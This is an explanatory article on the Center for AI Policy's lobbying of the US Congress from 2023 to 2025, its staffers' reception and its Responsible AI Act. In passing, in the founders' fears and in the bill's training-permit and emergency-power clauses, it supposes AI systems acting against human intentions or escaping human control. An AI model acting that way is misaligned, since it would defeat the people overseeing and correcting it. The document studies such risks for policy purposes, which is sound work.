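# The Center for AI Policy's reports on lobbying Congress about catastrophic AI risk

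## The Center for AI Policy and its work in Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C. From 2023 to 2025, it lobbied the U.S. Congress for binding law on the most advanced AI systems. Its founders feared catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either through misuse or because the systems act against human intentions.

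Staff from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) bluntly told Congress that they had come because of the risk of extinction from AI, and they asked it to pass a complete bill, the Responsible AI Act. CAIP published the bill in April 2024 and rewrote it in April 2025. Congress passed neither version. CAIP ran out of money in mid-2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, and a research fellow, Tristan Williams, published long accounts of the work that year, and most of what outsiders know about CAIP's reception in Congress comes from those accounts.

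### Four volunteers, then ten staff

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of AI experts publicly warned that the technology could cause catastrophic harm, but few of them were talking to Congress. Akash, who then worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit separate from CAIP, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers that May and June, as he and hath recount in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Akash then introduced the sympathetic staffers to Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher who was setting up CAIP, and helped draft its first legislation.

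CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Larsen (2023) announced it publicly that August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, describing its aim as building "stop button for AI" capacity in the federal government. He meant a new federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems, hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. He also wrote that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. He listed Green-Lowe, a lawyer, as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer.

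The Center for AI Policy soon softened its wording. Its August text had mentioned the stop button, but a hiring notice that closed on October 30, 2023, gave its focus as building government capacity "to safeguard AI development". In August the group wanted to hire a policy analyst, and by October it wanted a government affairs director, a lobbying role. Green-Lowe and Kraus were meanwhile learning to lobby themselves. By the time of an early interview, *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, they had met more than 50 staffers and were still drafting their model bill.

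CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original volunteer team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe took over as executive director and continued to write and edit the bill. He also wrote every funding application until October 2024, because CAIP had no fundraiser. The group reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. He estimated that it averaged about six full-time staff over its life.

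The people Green-Lowe hired knew Congress much better than the founders had. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and had worked for the House transportation committee. Kate Forscey had been a technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley. Mark Reddish came from a trade association for emergency call centers. Green-Lowe had been a product safety litigator and had advised homeless shelters on federal regulations.

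CAIP spent little on lobbying by Washington standards. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, counted $483,720 in reported spending from December 2023 to early 2025, all of it on CAIP's own staff. By the figure Green-Lowe used, Meta spent $24 million in 2024 alone, about fifty times CAIP's total.

The Center for AI Policy announced in its closing notice that it had stopped most operations for lack of funds. The exceptions were a network that trains young AI safety advocates and a free, confidential service that reviews draft bills. The corporation still existed, in case a donor wanted to revive it.

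### The documents and their authors' interests

This account relies mostly on three documents. The first is Larsen's announcement of August 28, 2023, which he wrote to introduce the group, recruit staff and ask for donations.

The second and longest is Green-Lowe's series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which he began in May 2025. The first post, "Please Donate to CAIP", was an appeal for money and his fullest account of what the group had done. In the next three, he argued that policy ideas do not spread by themselves, that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and that donors should reverse that ratio at once. The fifth lists policy ideas that nobody was promoting. In the last two, he argued that funders employed too many academics and judged grants too informally.

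Williams published the third document in September 2025, after CAIP closed. Writing in a personal capacity, he summarized much of Green-Lowe's series and added an account of CAIP's mistakes. He also asked readers to donate to other advocacy groups and called for a "CAIP 2.0".

All three authors wanted someone to fund this kind of work, and two of them were asking for their own organization. Their claims of success therefore need discounting, especially because Green-Lowe withheld the names of the offices that had accepted CAIP's advice, as Washington custom requires. Admissions that hurt the authors' case deserve more trust, but even these can be part of an appeal for money. Green-Lowe, for example, mentioned the founders' inexperience to explain why the results should impress donors more than they might at first.

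Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. The critics he cited argued that this lobbying, funded by technology fortunes, would raise barriers for smaller AI firms and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination. CAIP's seed money came partly from Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CAIP replied on its website that it took no money from companies designing or building AI. Most of its support came from individuals it declined to name, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or hedge funds.

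### What its tax status allowed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) nonprofit under US tax law. It could lobby as much as it liked in pursuit of its mission and endorse candidates for office, as it did before the 2024 elections. Ordinary charities, which are 501(c)(3)s, may lobby only within limits and may not endorse candidates. Green-Lowe thought the status also let CAIP be more candid, since a group that openly exists to lobby about catastrophe can get straight to the point.

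Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no tax deduction. Large pools of charitable money are also hard to reach, because foundations, employers' matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) often cannot give to such a group. Williams estimated that this closes off about 38 percent of American giving. A charity that passes too much money to 501(c)(4) groups can endanger its own charitable status. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 percent of CAIP's work would have qualified as charitable, and in 2025 he was setting up a companion charity to do that work. CAIP ran short of money before the tax authorities had approved the application.

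### Why Congress

Green-Lowe bases his case for Congress on the companies' incentives. A developer that releases a risky model keeps the profit and the market share, while everyone shares the danger. More research on the danger will not change these incentives, so an outside institution has to. He looked for one that could overrule companies worth many billions of dollars and whose decisions would still stand when the most dangerous systems arrived, and he concluded that only Congress met both requirements. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, the Center for AI Policy's funding appeal, likewise called federal regulation "the only reliable way" to restrain American developers.

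Green-Lowe ruled out the alternatives to Congress. A president can act quickly, but the next one can undo it, whereas Congress very rarely repeals its own statutes. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 lasted only until his successor took office. State laws bind companies, but Congress can override them, and federal politicians can pressure a governor, as California's congressional delegation did before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, in September 2024. Companies can also outspend states. Green-Lowe compared Meta's lobbying budget with the $20 million that California spends on the entire civil division of its justice department.

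He trusted voluntary standards least. They fail if a single company stays out, and a company that signs up can withdraw later. His example was OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, which he said the company broke without financial penalty.

Congress rarely passes laws, which is the obvious objection to CAIP's work. Akash was struck in his meetings by how many steps there are at which a bill can fail, and Green-Lowe called the Congress of 2023 and 2024 historically unproductive. He answered that CAIP did not need a law in any particular year. Disasters had made it possible to pass laws that were once unthinkable. The PATRIOT Act followed the attacks of September 11, and the Dodd-Frank banking law followed the financial crisis of 2008. He wanted a finished bill and staffers who trusted CAIP to be in place before a comparable AI disaster. He thought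 the movement had already wasted one such opening in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed and nobody had a concrete policy to offer. The strategy is reasonable, but it is very hard for a donor to check, since years without legislation are expected even if it is sound.

His dismissal of the states has held up less well. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026 and that a New York law would follow in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements are a good deal less than CAIP wanted, but they are binding. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) described three major federal proposals, none of which had become law.

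### How an office works

Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House of Representatives, each with a separate office. Lobbyists seldom meet the members themselves. Akash ranked the staff who matter for legislation from most to least influential: the chief of staff; the legislative director, who oversees the member's policy work; legislative assistants, who each cover several subjects; legislative correspondents, who mostly answer mail from voters; and then interns and fellows. Akash dealt mainly with legislative assistants and correspondents. The ranking is loose because members run their offices as they please, and an intern whom a member trusts on a subject may have real influence.

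Congressional staffers are all short of time. By Green-Lowe's rough calculation, a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If an area such as technology and telecommunications contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If 25 AI proposals are in circulation, each gets one hour, or perhaps 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. Williams later mistakenly repeated this last figure as the time a staffer has for AI altogether, which Green-Lowe had put at 25 hours. In practice, staffers don't divide their year evenly. Akash found them eager to talk about AI in mid-2023 because it was suddenly in the news. Still, the calculation explains why a long policy paper emailed to someone who has never studied computing tends to go unread.

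Some people familiar with Washington take a more negative view of the staffer's job. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, wrote that staffers mostly take calls from voters and make interest groups feel heard. The commenter said that outside lobbyists write most of the bills, and that senior staff supervise without being very picky about details.

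Each chamber of Congress divides its work among committees with their own staffs, and a bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full chamber votes. Even an approved bill expires if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four AI bills that CAIP supported, and in 2025 Green-Lowe was hoping some of them would be reintroduced. Every year, Congress also takes up the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy, and the appropriations bills that fund the government. Green-Lowe regarded these as essentially the only bills Congress must pass. Advocates therefore try to attach their measures to them, and CAIP tried this in its last months.

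### How CAIP lobbied

CAIP lobbied Congress mainly through half-hour meetings. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter, and he counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. These figures are only roughly consistent, because the total averages a little over fifty meetings a quarter, while Congress has 535 offices and some 250 committees and subcommittees. Either few offices had anyone in charge of AI, or CAIP met people quarterly only in the later period, when it had two full-time lobbyists.

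CAIP held other events largely to find new staffers to meet. Its eight panel briefings reached more than 150 staffers, by Williams's count, and covered subjects they already cared about: education, music, the workforce and, according to CAIP, cybersecurity in March 2025. It also ran happy hours where staffers could meet AI researchers. Op-eds and research papers helped it get meetings too, since a staffer who had seen CAIP in the press was more likely to accept one.

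In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks on working systems. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, CAIP said it was confident that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate.

The students also helped with a political weakness, since congressional offices kept asking whom CAIP represented and its staff of ten in Washington had no good answer. Green-Lowe extended the student network to 25 colleges and began approaching national associations of teachers, social workers and firefighters. He planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall of 2025 to speak to their own representatives, but CAIP ran out of money before then.

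## What the lobbyists reported from their meetings

Green-Lowe's accounts of CAIP's 406 congressional meetings consist of general impressions and a few dated incidents. He reports that offices would usually listen to even a blunt warning about the dangers of AI, and that whether they invited CAIP back depended more on what it asked Congress to do than on the warning itself.

### The warning

Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be a catastrophic danger to the public. Others had never heard anyone explain the idea calmly and simply enough for them to consider it. In December 2024, he surprised at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, he met a representative who did not know that people cannot readily interpret the inner workings of large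 language models, the systems behind chatbots. That April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is. García Martínez, who briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), later quoted these examples in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* to support her own work.

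These examples concern the background knowledge that an argument about catastrophe relies on, rather than catastrophe itself. For example, someone who assumes engineers can read what goes on inside a model will also assume the engineers would notice a dangerous one.

Live demonstrations got around some of this. A CAIP collaborator recalled a staffer saying "that's terrifying" about a demonstration at a CAIP event. This is a single remark, reported secondhand by someone encouraging others to donate. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recounts a British staffer telling her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She often jokes that a robot doing a backflip gets more across than a polished pitch. Showing a system doing something alarming could plausibly persuade people whose own experience of AI is unimpressive,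 because they would otherwise have to take the warning on trust.

Some lawmakers had heard the warning and were unconvinced, though Green-Lowe's stories of ignorance tend to obscure this. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Politico that fear was not enough reason to legislate and that he needed to know what harm a law would prevent. In the same article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were really that dangerous.

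Congress spent much of 2023 and 2024 on two non-binding reports about AI. Green-Lowe wrote that a few members and many staffers had pushed for a full assessment of the catastrophic risks. By his account, the words "existential" and "alignment" (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) appeared only in two footnotes that dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence.

### The request

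Green-Lowe wrote that when CAIP's lobbyists raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Congressional offices responded much better to mandatory audits, in which private examiners would check advanced AI systems for dangers. The offices listened respectfully, invited CAIP back to meet more senior staff and sometimes asked for its help with their own bills.

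Green-Lowe conceded that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. But he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about, and he preferred some progress toward a modest policy to essentially none toward the best one. He placed any binding requirement on American developers, even mandatory audits, at the very edge of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians will seriously discuss.

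When a reader asked what would make a moratorium open to discussion, Green-Lowe said he could only speculate, because CAIP had not been studying attitudes toward one. He guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, large enough to make major headlines on most days for months. A smaller movement might be enough if there were very credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would all join, since a major objection is that rivals would pull ahead. Testimony from the AI industry would also help, but only if sincere. Washington had been skeptical when large technology companies asked for regulation, and he thought this skepticism was probably right, because most of those companies had later reversed their positions.

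For offices that wanted to act but found the main bill too ambitious, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP work* page also recommended a 2025 Action Plan of small proposals that they could take up that year. García Martínez found that British lawmakers needed something similar. One stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, and she has since raised possible next steps earlier in her meetings.

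### What offices asked

Offices often asked CAIP what some other group thought of its policy. Most will support a bill only if they think it has a good chance of passing, which depends partly on who supports and opposes it. CAIP therefore kept in touch with technology companies, open-source developers, academics, AI ethics advocates and copyright holders such as the record labels, including those who disagreed with it. At times nobody on its staff had the job of finding out what other groups thought, and Green-Lowe wrote that this hurt CAIP's credibility. Offices also asked whom CAIP represented and whom it had consulted about its bill.

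Many of the staffers Akash met in 2023 also asked if he had draft legislation, and he had none. He concluded that people take a lobbyist more seriously if he brings a draft, even a short one. One commenter on the account by Akash and hath explained that staffers get annoyed when someone brings them an unfamiliar problem and expects them to think of the solution, and would rather receive a finished product that they can rewrite or throw away.

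A lobbyist could convince a staffer that AI is dangerous without being able to answer any of these questions, and vice versa.

### The case for saying it openly

Green-Lowe thought that groups worried about AI catastrophe should say so, but some of them worked hard to look like mainstream think tanks that covered a broad range of issues. He argued that politicians who believed a group was an ordinary national security think tank would have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency, because thousands of other policy professionals in Washington look the same and most have better connections or credentials. Politicians who realized it wasn't one would know that the group misrepresents itself and does it badly, and they wouldn't ask for its advice.

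It is a little too simple to judge a group by whether politicians would contact it about AI. A think tank with a broad reputation might have other aims, such as being heard by offices that would turn down a meeting about extinction. It might also want to avoid attacks from hostile politicians, a motive Green-Lowe himself mentioned, citing Senator Ted Cruz. And an office can know that a think tank worries about AI and still value its work on other subjects.

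Akash believed that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, and that newcomers could do real damage by lobbying badly. One fairly prominent figure in AI governance had told him outright not to go. But he thought the prevailing caution had slowed useful work considerably and made him less direct than he should have been.

CAIP was more open about its warning than about its request. Green-Lowe, its director, wrote publicly that the group made its proposals as strong as it could without losing Congress's attention. This is a normal way to lobby, but a staffer who heard only the case for audits could have left without learning that Green-Lowe thought a moratorium would probably work better.

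### Fitting the pitch to the time

Green-Lowe estimates that a staffer has an hour a year for each AI proposal, or 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. This estimate depends heavily on his illustrative figure of 25 competing proposals. With ten, each would get two and a half hours. The estimate also makes CAIP's access look rather good, since a half-hour meeting every quarter adds up to two hours a year, twice what an even split would give each proposal.

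Green-Lowe thought that, given half an hour, a staffer who already knew the subject could assess a proposal in 20 minutes and spend the other ten recommending it to the boss. But he pictured the typical staffer as a fairly recent political science graduate who had never tried to write code. That staffer would get stuck on the jargon and ask colleagues with the same background, who would agree that the proposal sounded like science fiction. The staffer would then give up halfway through and move on to the next task.

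He therefore wanted lobbyists to deliver the message in person and keep it very simple. A two-page handout with color graphs might work, but a vivid anecdote or a single good analogy was more likely to. Akash learned much the same by trial and error. During his trip he was still writing a response to a federal consultation. It ended up longer than 20 pages, and he came to think it should have been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, he started bringing a one-page summary of its ideas to his meetings. He also wished he had brought business cards, which people seemed to love.

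García Martínez adds that lawmakers have to be able to repeat the argument, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they support it. A dense briefing may persuade someone in the meeting but be forgotten by the next day. One of the lines she uses is "AI is grown, not built," meaning that engineers train a system on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities line by line, as they would with ordinary software.

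### Akash's meetings in 2023

The closest comparison to CAIP's experience is Akash's 50 to 70 meetings in mid-2023. He met the same sort of staffers, but he had no bill to promote. He wanted to raise awareness and hear what offices thought of his regulatory ideas. He told them he worked on global security risks from advanced AI and listed loss of control among several dangers, without making it the main one.

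Many staffers told Akash they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some said they were quite worried about systems like SkyNet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. He had expected them to laugh at extinction as science fiction. They rarely planned to do anything about the risk, and commonly said they were glad somebody else was thinking about it. Staffers in about a tenth of the offices said their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or take a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. He thought finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

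His results are poor evidence for softening the warning, because he came to regret doing so. In the original account he said he would probably emphasize loss of control more if he did it again. In a later comment he went further and stressed the importance of explaining sudden jumps in AI capabilities and AI systems that automate AI research. He also thought policymakers were more interested in such explanations than before.

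Akash described Congress's Overton window in 2023 as extremely wide, while Green-Lowe in 2025 found hardly any room for binding rules. Part of the difference is that Akash was mostly describing how people reacted to a warning, and Green-Lowe was describing how they reacted to a request. Opinion may also have hardened between the two accounts. One commenter on Akash's account doubted that the window had ever been that wide, partly because AI's military uses gave the government strong reasons to keep developing it.

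### ControlAI in Britain and North America

ControlAI gave British lawmakers a much blunter warning. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and it asked each lawmaker to support a public statement. The statement opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, and ends with a call for Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. All of the first staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) who saw it said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

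García Martínez hands lawmakers the list of people who signed the original expert warning in 2023, so they don't have to take her word for the danger. After they have read the names, she explains what worries those people. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. The early count surprised people who worked on AI safety, according to the post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*.

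Support then grew faster. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, of whom 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after their meeting. At that rate, the meetings account for about 80 signatures at most. The others came from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez wrote that once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues and new signatures took less effort. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of how well the briefing itself persuades people.

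The British results fit Green-Lowe's advice better than they might seem to. ControlAI's warning was as stark as CAIP's, but the statement made a mild request, that the government keep a promise it had already made. The group called for a ban more directly as lawmakers came to understand the problem. By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers were asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

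ControlAI met lawmakers themselves in 126 of its first 140 introductory briefings, whereas CAIP mostly met staffers. Supporting a statement also commits a politician to much less than sponsoring a bill.

Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff while openly calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence. That is harder to reconcile with the blank stares, but the count shows only that offices agreed to meet, and Green-Lowe's complaint was about what happened in the meetings. The Canadian figures are more informative because they include a result. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reported briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers for ControlAI since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians there now publicly support the group's statement.

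Congress has also changed since CAIP closed, so Green-Lowe's report on moratorium requests is best read as a description of 2023 to 2025. In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee discussed their own fears about AI at a roundtable, and Rep. Min's office posted an account, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), with the word "destruction" in its headline. That September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills to ban the technology in the United States and Britain.

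### How far to trust the reports

Green-Lowe's impressions come from the offices that agreed to meet CAIP, and he did not say how many refused. He also had no comparison group of similar offices that CAIP did not contact, which would have shown what staffers came to believe from the news. Researchers made such a comparison in an experiment in Michigan, where they randomly chose state legislators to receive messages from constituents and found that the contact raised the probability of support for a bill by 12 percent.

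lgonza tried to supply a comparison for ControlAI by setting its campaign beside eight other British ones, and judged it among the fastest. The campaigns asked for very different things, though, from a low-commitment parliamentary motion to public support for a specific bill. lgonza and a co-author also belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, as they disclosed, and they were recommending it to donors. Green-Lowe had a similar interest.

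Staffers' courtesy also makes it hard to tell whether a meeting was useful. Akash noted that staffers are supposed to be kind and will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. García Martínez found the same in Britain. The commenter who described staffers' impatience with unsolved problems also believed that many of them have their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen.

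Green-Lowe agreed that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humoring it is easier than offending it. But he wrote that CAIP routinely had several meetings with legislative directors and committee staff lawyers, who routinely contacted CAIP to ask for its opinion. Such requests are better evidence than a friendly meeting, because an office has no need to seek out a group it is only humoring. García Martínez likewise advised judging a meeting by what people did afterwards, such as making introductions or taking a public position. Outsiders can check ControlAI's public supporters, but Green-Lowe did not name the offices that sought CAIP's advice or say how many there were.

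His evidence on moratoriums is even weaker. He did not say how many meetings had ended in blank stares, or who was speaking for CAIP at the time. CAIP used inexperienced volunteers in its "stop button" days, but by 2025 its lobbyists each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. If the volunteers raised the idea more often, some of the blank stares may have been reactions to them rather than to the idea. When García Martínez gets discouraging feedback, she asks how many people it came from, and she requires much more of it before giving up a central message. She kept the word "extinction" for that reason.

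## The bills CAIP wrote and the public record of its influence

Outsiders can check much of what CAIP put on paper, though not what staffers told Green-Lowe in private meetings. CAIP published two editions of the Responsible AI Act, endorsed other people's bills and filed the lobbying disclosures that federal law requires.

### The 2024 edition

CAIP had a draft of its bill online by March 11, 2024. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. CAIP formally announced the bill on April 9 in *Release* (2024). That day, Politico Pro reported that the draft had no congressional sponsors, according to the post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

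In *RTFB*, the commentator thezvi went through the bill's provisions, skipping what he took to be boilerplate. The bill would have created a new federal agency led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The agency would classify AI systems by how dangerous they might become, at first based on the amount of computation used in their final training run. Developers using fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would have no obligations. Developers using more would have to register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, they would have to stop training and report it as a "high-concern" system.

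A high-concern system would need four permits: for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. Three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days, with help from private evaluators. The applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. To get a training permit, a developer would have to predict the system's abilities and explain how it would keep the system from escaping during training. Makers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

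Someone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium for up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval.

Among critics of regulation, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called CAIP's bill the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career, and Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it unconstitutional. thezvi thought the bill serious and thoughtful, but agreed with Chilson about one clause. Normally, when Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under CAIP's bill, changing a single threshold or consequence by 20 percent would have made it a different rule. thezvi wanted that provision removed.

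He also disliked the scoring system, which counted an applicant's reputation. A developer could meet every technical requirement and still not know whether it would get a permit, and officials could use their discretion to shut out newcomers or people the government disliked. An acquaintance of his with political experience outside AI called the draft "a very good v1" but thought that building a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake.

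### What changed in 2025

Green-Lowe described the April 2025 rewrite as friendlier to Republicans, who by then controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. It relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that, under the rewrite, independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the auditors' work before issuing a permit. The announcement mentions only deployment permits, whereas the 2024 edition required four kinds of permit.

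CAIP also replaced the computing threshold with a financial one. The 2025 edition exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, along with those who make narrow AI for limited uses. This addressed the complaint from thezvi and others that a threshold of 10²⁴ operations was too low. But as training gets cheaper, increasingly capable systems fall below a dollar threshold. A developer who produced a dangerous system for $900 million would not need an audit.

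Green-Lowe, the bill's main author, told prospective donors that it could not guarantee safety and would mostly catch accidents from hasty, near-term releases. On its *Model Legislation* (2025) page, CAIP told congressional offices that the same bill was "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. Both claims can be true, since a minimum may not be enough, but an office that read only the web page would have thought more highly of the bill than Green-Lowe seems to have.

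### A new model under the 2025 edition

If a company decided to spend $2 billion training a general-purpose AI system, the law would apply well before the system existed. Any wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report to the government. If the company trained the system in one of the largest data centers, the operator would have to meet minimum physical security and cybersecurity standards and verify its customers' identities.

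These reports would go to a team of government experts who track AI hardware and software. Green-Lowe wanted them partly to prepare for a moratorium, which CAIP thought the government should be able to impose but did not advocate. He wrote that the government had no list of the country's data centers. If it decided to halt advanced AI research tomorrow, it would first need several months to hire experts, agree on standards and find out who owned the chips.

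Before releasing a model, the company would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could issue a permit, require further safeguards first, or block the release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. To judge audits competently, the office would have special powers to hire technical staff quickly and pay them closer to industry salaries.

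Green-Lowe argues that compulsory audits would give evaluators more bargaining power. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but because they don't have to, they can dictate the terms and ignore objections. By his account, most evaluators get a preview version that lacks some of the final product's abilities, and often too little time to test it. If a company could not release its model without a satisfactory audit, it would have a reason to give the auditor proper access and to fix what the auditor found.

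This works only if the auditor is willing to say no. A company that chooses and pays its auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one, as critics of financial auditing have long complained, so the government's review matters a great deal. The 2025 edition moved work out of the agency but still depended on an agency that understood frontier AI.

The audit also comes late, since a company might use a powerful model internally for months before seeking to release it, or lose control of it during training. The 2024 edition's training permit addressed that danger directly.

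A deployment permit would not protect a developer from lawsuits. If the developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, the bill would make them jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. Green-Lowe wanted to stop developers from shifting responsibility to business partners with too little money to pay. The federal government could also sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Private groups could sue under the bill only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. He thought liability was needed on top of audits because a company will always know things about its own model that regulators do not.

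If the model began to cause catastrophic harm or escape human control, the government could use emergency powers to intervene, and the bill provides compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe acknowledged that some disasters would unfold too fast for any government to stop, and others slowly enough for Congress to legislate. He wanted the powers for disasters that last days or weeks. He thought that without rules in place, officials might hesitate over what the law allowed, or overreact to a minor threat by nationalizing the whole industry.

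Kraus reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's final newsletter, that policy analyst Claudia Wilson had completed an estimate of the bill's total cost to government and business, but he did not give the figure. Wilson finished it after the bill had come out, in CAIP's last normal week of work, so the group's lobbyists had little time to use it. When Green-Lowe discussed the race with China, he imagined full testing adding about three weeks to a release.

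### The smaller proposals

In *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that January, CAIP set out three measures much narrower than the Act:

- legal protection for AI company employees who report that their employer has broken the law, failed to keep a public safety commitment or built a model that might cause critical harm
- programs for AI companies and security researchers to share good practice, and a rule that AI companies report cybersecurity incidents to the government
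- emergency planning by the government, and a requirement that developers of the most powerful models write basic safety plans and share them with officials

The group had proposed much the same list in July 2024, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024). Williams wrote that the group also drafted model legislation for each of the 2025 measures.

The whistleblower proposal came closest to succeeding. Green-Lowe raised the gap in existing law with at least five offices, and five months later, in May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Green-Lowe had known a few weeks ahead that a whistleblower bill was coming, and CAIP's *Bill Endorsements* page listed the act among the bills whose sponsors had published CAIP's endorsement. This suggests that CAIP was well informed and perhaps useful to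 the bill's supporters. It doesn't show that CAIP gave Grassley the idea, and Green-Lowe never said that Grassley's office was one of the five.

### Endorsements, letters and edits

Green-Lowe's claim that CAIP had endorsed about a dozen bills is reasonably well supported. Kraus named eight that never passed, including Grassley's. *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee Republicans, 2024) lists CAIP as an endorser of a ninth. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee*, CAIP welcomed three more, which makes twelve if welcoming a bill counts as endorsing it.

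The committee's list of endorsers for H.R. 9497 is the best evidence of CAIP's influence, because CAIP did not compile it. But the other ten endorsers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which CAIP wanted to regulate. The bill would have set up a center for research on AI safety and reliability. It passed committee in September 2024 but went no further. That November, CAIP organized a letter in which twelve organizations asked congressional leaders to pass several AI bills that had cleared committee. None of the bills became law before the session ended.

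Green-Lowe also wrote that three sponsors had quoted CAIP in their press releases. One was probably Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat whom CAIP lists alongside Grassley. Grassley would be a fourth, since Green-Lowe was still waiting for a whistleblower bill to appear when he gave that total. A quotation in a press release shows that an office found CAIP's support respectable enough to advertise, but the office had already written the bill by then.

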